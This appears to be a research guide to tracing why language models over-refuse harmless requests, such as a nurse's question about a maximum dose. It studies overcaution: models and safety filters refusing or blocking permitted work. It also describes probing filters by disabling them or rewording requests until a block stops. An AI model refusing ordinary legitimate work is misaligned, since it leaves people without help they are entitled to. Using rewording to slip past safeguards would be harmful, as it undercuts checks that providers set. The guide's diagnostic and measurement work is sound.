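Models choose their words partly at random, so one refusal may be a fluke. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Harmless requests may be more or less stable.

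Ten runs are a reasonable start, though even ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 69%. Lowering the temperature would give steadier results, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it because doing so changes the behavior under study.

Each run needs a new conversation, since Anthropic warns that continuing after a classifier block leads to more blocks. Testers should also turn fallback off, because after one fallback the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, and they would be measuring the wrong model.

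### Remove the classifiers and the system prompt

If the refusal came from an app, the tester can send the same question through the API, which removes both the app's system prompt and its extra filters. If the model then answers, the tester can add back only the system prompt to help determine which of the two caused the refusal.

Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but customers can't turn off Google's protections against the most serious harms. Microsoft says that the API for Azure, its cloud service, can still return the risk category and severity level when a customer has stopped a filter from blocking. One run then shows both what the filter would have done and how the model answers.

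In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (April 2026) reported that the service refused harmless requests, including medical appointment bookings, even with the filters for violence and self-harm at their most lenient level. People who replied suggested a built-in safety layer, a stricter new model or overloaded servers. Moving to another region reportedly solved the problem, but the two regions could have differed in any of these ways. Nobody in the discussion posted the filter's verdicts, so the cause remained unknown.

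Removing the system prompt can also stop a classifier from blocking a request. One of Anthropic's classifier categories covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic notes that the wording responsible may be in the system prompt. If a hospital's system prompt tells the assistant to write out its full reasoning before every answer, a classifier might block the nurse's harmless question because of that instruction.

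### Change the request

Next, the tester can add the missing context, then compare matched harmless and harmful versions of the request. Each new version should change only one thing, such as the phrase "maximum dose" or the user's job on a ward. Instructions about the form of the answer should stay the same, because *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer. In its test on judging offensiveness, one Llama 2 model refused 74% of the time under the least restrictive instructions.

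The tester can calculate d' and c with a few dozen matched pairs. Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests to avoid infinite z-scores. If a model refuses 20 of 20 harmful requests and 8 of 20 harmless ones, the corrected rates are 97.6% and 40.5%, which give a d' of 2.2 and a c of −0.9.

### Look inside the model, then retrain it

If the model writes out its reasoning, researchers can start by looking there for the point where it settles on refusing, before they probe any hidden states. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model finish ten times from each point. If refusals of the nurse's request became common only after a sentence about overdoses, the model may have misjudged the risk. If they became common after a sentence such as "I never give doses", a fixed rule would be the more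 likely cause.

Researchers with access to the model's word probabilities can also measure how close it is to refusing. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing behavior to training data, used the probability that a small Llama model would begin an answer with "I can't". This measure can reveal changes too small to show up in ten runs. But it separated refusals from other answers only moderately well, scoring 0.764 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could also easily miss a refusal phrased as a polite referral to a doctor.

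The next step is to examine the model's hidden states, and then to retrain it with one factor changed. Retraining is usually the only way to separate the effect of the training examples from that of the rewards.

Company records are quick to read, but they come last because they mostly concern the distal cause and are easier to search once you know which component to look up. For example, Anthropic's help page calls Fable's blocking safeguards "intentionally broad" but doesn't show whether lawyers had any part in the choice.

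### What each cause predicts

The table assumes that only one cause is at work.

| Step | Classifier | Weak use of context | Bare examples | Lopsided reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the response | Block code, error or fallback | Ordinary text | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Repeat the request | Usually the same result | May vary | May vary | May vary |
| Turn classifiers off | Answers | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
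| Remove the system prompt | Still blocks, unless the prompt set it off | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Add context | May still block | Still refuses | Refuses while the trigger remains | Answers if harm now seems unlikely enough |
| Reword, keeping the meaning | May stop blocking | May answer | Answers if the trigger is gone | Still refuses |
| Compare harmless and harmful versions | May block both | Often refuses both | Refuses both if they share the trigger | Refuses the harmful one and many harmless ones |
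| Measure d' and c | Change when the classifier is off | Low d' on many topics | Low d' on look-alikes | Normal d', low c |
| Probe hidden states | Harmless, no coming refusal | Harmful | Harmful or harmless | Harmless, then refusal |
| Retrain the model | Still blocks | Larger model answers | Answers after training with reasons | Answers after training with equal penalties |
| Read company records | Broad block or recent update | Small model chosen for cost | Many unexplained refusals in the data | Guidelines that punish risk most |
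| Result that counts against it | Same refusal with classifiers off | Model correctly explains why the request is safe | Reasons make no difference | Equal penalties make no difference |

The table shows tendencies, and several cells could be wrong for a particular model. When two causes are each enough to produce a refusal, removing one makes no difference, so a reader relying on the last row would wrongly rule out the cause that was removed.

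Legal and commercial incentives have no column because they act through one of these components. If a model were equally strict under very different legal conditions, that would be evidence against fear of lawsuits as the cause, unless the company uses one setting everywhere to save effort.

### The nurse's question, with two invented outcomes

Every result in the two cases below is invented for illustration.

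In the first case, a hospital's app refuses to state the maximum dose of paracetamol. The log shows a block in the self-harm category and no text from the model. Asking again in ten new conversations produces ten blocks. The hospital then sets the filter to record its verdicts without blocking. The model answers 4 grams all ten times, and the filter marks each question as medium severity. Removing the system prompt changes nothing. When "maximum dose" is replaced with "daily limit", the filter lets the question through.

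The filter is therefore the proximate cause, and it seems to react to particular words. The hospital doesn't need to probe or retrain the model, which was answering correctly all along. The provider's release notes show that it tightened the self-harm filter a week earlier but give no reason, so the distal cause remains unknown.

In the second case, the hospital runs an open model with no classifiers. The reply is ordinary text telling the nurse to ask a doctor, and it appears in nine of ten runs, with or without the system prompt. Stating in the system prompt that all users are ward nurses only reduces the number to seven. When asked directly, the model answers that telling a ward nurse the limit would be safe, so weak understanding seems an unlikely cause.

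The hospital then tests 200 harmless questions about doses and 200 harmful ones. The model refuses 80 of the harmless questions and 199 of the harmful ones, which gives a d' of 2.7 and a c of −1.1. At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states for the nurse's question fall among those for harmless requests. Either the training examples or the reward could still be the cause.

The developer agrees to retrain the model. Removing the refusals about drugs from the examples hardly changes the results. Restoring those refusals and making the two penalties equal cuts refusals to 24 of the harmless questions and 188 of the harmful ones. d' is still 2.7 but c is −0.2, so the reward had mostly moved the cutoff. The rating guidelines penalize any answer that states a dose, and the notes behind them cover overdoses but not lawsuits, so the distal cause was probably concern about harm.

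### The missing experiment

Tracing one refusal doesn't show which causes matter most in general. For that, researchers would need to vary the main suspects together, and none of the experiments described so far does this. Three factors with two levels each give eight conditions:

- training examples with or without reasons
- an equal or a heavy penalty for risky answers
- a small or a large model.

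Both models should come from the same family and have the same pretraining data. The examples with and without reasons should contain the same requests and refusals. In those without reasons, a neutral sentence should replace each reason, because de la Fuente and Conmy found that even a filler sentence can strongly affect what a model learns. The reasons should explain why the rule exists and where it stops applying. In the equal-penalty condition, the penalty for a harmful answer would be the same as for a needless refusal. In the heavy-penalty condition, it might be 99 times as large.

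Researchers should test each model after training it on the examples and again after the reward training, which might erase what the model learned from the examples. They can also test all eight finished models with and without a classifier, since this requires no further training.

This table gives invented over-refusal rates for the eight conditions.

| Model | Examples | Equal penalty | Heavy penalty |
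|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Bare | 10% | 50% |
| Small | With reasons | 8% | 30% |
| Large | Bare | 6% | 20% |
| Large | With reasons | 4% | 12% |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes. Over-refusal averages 28% with the heavy penalty and 7% with the equal penalty, so the penalty's main effect is 21 percentage points. Using a small model adds 14 points on average, and leaving out reasons adds 8.

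An interaction means that one factor changes the effect of another. In these invented results, the heavy penalty adds an average of 31 points in the small model but only 11 in the large one, as the theory of cost thresholds predicts. The example-based account would have the most support if reasons made a large difference even with equal penalties, but they lower over-refusal by only 2 points then.

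Whether two factors interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in odds or in percentage points. A reward gap that roughly doubles the odds of refusing raises the refusal rate from 5% to 10% in one model and from 33% to 51% in another. The effect on the odds is the same in both models, but the increase is 5 percentage points in the first and 18 in the second. Researchers should therefore report effects on both scales.

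Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts is a good precedent for crossing the factors and asking every question in every condition. But judging by the degrees of freedom they report, their analysis of d' and c included only main effects, so it can't show whether a prompt affects some models more than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* used logistic regression and a global sensitivity measure to compare several sources of false refusal. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a method for comparing many models while accounting for each question's difficulty. Researchers could extend it to the three factors here, using a version suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

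### Why blame doesn't divide into percentages

The share of over-refusal that seems to come from rewards can depend on the order in which we change the conditions. In the invented results, the over-refusal rate is 4% in the best condition and 50% in the worst, a difference of 46 points. If we start from the best condition and introduce the heavy penalty first, the rate rises from 4% to 12%, so the penalty seems to account for 8 of the 46 points, or 17%. If we instead switch to the small model and remove the reasons first, adding the penalty raises the rate from 10% to 50%, so it seems to account for 40 points, or 87%.

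Both calculations are correct. Most of the damage occurs only when the causes are present together, so no fact about the models determines how to divide it. The Shapley value, which averages over all six possible orders, attributes 48% of the damage to the penalty. That division is a convention, and the figure would change if the experiment used a different value for the heavy penalty or a smaller model as the small one. It is more useful to report how much over-refusal would fall if a developer changed only one factor.

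### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the true over-refusal rates in two conditions are 10% and 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, researchers need this many prompts in each condition:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 683

The first bracket sets the risk of a false alarm and the chance of detection. The second is the variance of the yes-or-no results, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates.

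Using the same prompts in both conditions reduces the number of prompts needed. Some questions are more likely to cause refusals whatever the training, so Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question. If the answers in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 350 shared prompts are enough. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of calculation and for McNemar's test, which suits yes-or-no answers to shared prompts.

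Each main effect in the eight-condition design compares four conditions with the other four, so detecting a 5-point effect would take only about 170 separate prompts per condition. Detecting a 5-point interaction, such as a penalty that adds 15 points in small models and 10 in large ones, takes about 680 per condition. Both figures assume refusal rates of 10% to 15%, and rates near 50% would roughly double them.

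Paraphrases don't count as separate prompts, because ten wordings of each of 68 questions provide less information than 680 different questions. In Miller's examples from real tests, accounting for related questions made the margin of error up to three times as large.

More prompts also can't make up for too few trained models. Two copies trained with the same settings can differ because of random factors, such as the order of the training examples. If this makes over-refusal vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single copies has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, almost as large as the 5-point effect. Averaging five copies per condition lowers this to 1.9 points but requires training 40 models, which is probably why researchers seldom run experiments like this.

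### Threats to validity

A classifier or the model itself can change during a test. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on August 6, 2026, in its own apps and API, with other cloud services to follow, so for a while testers using different services could have got different results from the same model. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's study had names that didn't specify a fixed version, so repeating the test would test whichever version the company was running at the time. Testers can reduce the effect of such changes by alternating between conditions on the same day.

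Disputed labels can also distort the result. For questions about doses, several clinicians should label each request without seeing the model's answers. Researchers should then check whether the result holds without the requests on which the clinicians disagree.

Scoring errors can make a refusal rate look too high or too low. In Jordan's data, a search for common refusal phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. Two AI judges put the rates at 20.9% for GPT-5 mini and 11.5% for Opus 5. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in a more conversational way that the search missed.

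Researchers who use an automated method to find refusals should check a sample of answers by hand, including some that the method didn't flag. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 answers flagged by a phrase search and found that 63 were refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. But checking only flagged answers can't show how many refusals the search missed.

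Even a fairly good judge's errors make effects harder to detect. If a judge misses 10% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of other answers, true refusal rates of 10% and 15% appear as 13.5% and 17.8%. Detecting the difference would then take about 1,140 prompts per condition instead of 683. Agreement between judges is reassuring only for the measure they agree on. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges that often disagreed about harmful compliance, so estimates of d' and c could depend on the judge even when over-refusal rates don't.

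Models may also have seen a public benchmark during training. The six models in Jordan's initial screening refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, which has been public since 2023, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer test. FalseReject may be harder, but developers have also had years to train on *XSTest* or similar prompts. Testing with new, unpublished prompts avoids this problem.

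Finally, when researchers test many differences, some are likely to appear significant by chance. Eight conditions allow 28 pairwise comparisons. When Chandrahas corrected for 36 comparisons among nine models on a general knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer statistically significant. Researchers should choose the few effects they care about before they see the results.

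### What outsiders can do

Anyone with API access can do the early steps, from saving the stop reason to measuring d' and c, although some developers don't allow customers to turn filters off. Inspect, a free testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, can log which model answered and the category of a classifier block, according to the institute's guide *Fallbacks*. When a fallback model answers, the log doesn't give the category, which is another reason to test with fallback off. The guide also warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt. Testers can set Inspect to report refusals as errors instead.

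Outsiders can also repeat the same questions every week to catch changes that a company hasn't announced. They need a reliable way to recognize refusals, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that open-source tools for this perform much worse than proprietary models.

For a closed model, these checks can often identify a classifier or system prompt as the cause, but they can't distinguish the effects of training examples from those of rewards, because both produce the same kind of ordinary text. Outsiders could run the eight-condition experiment on open models, if they can afford the training, to learn which combinations are enough to cause over-refusal. Only the developer could confirm that one of those combinations explains why its model refused the nurse. A good report to the developer would include the request ID, the time, the results of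 all ten runs and the smallest change in wording that produced an answer.
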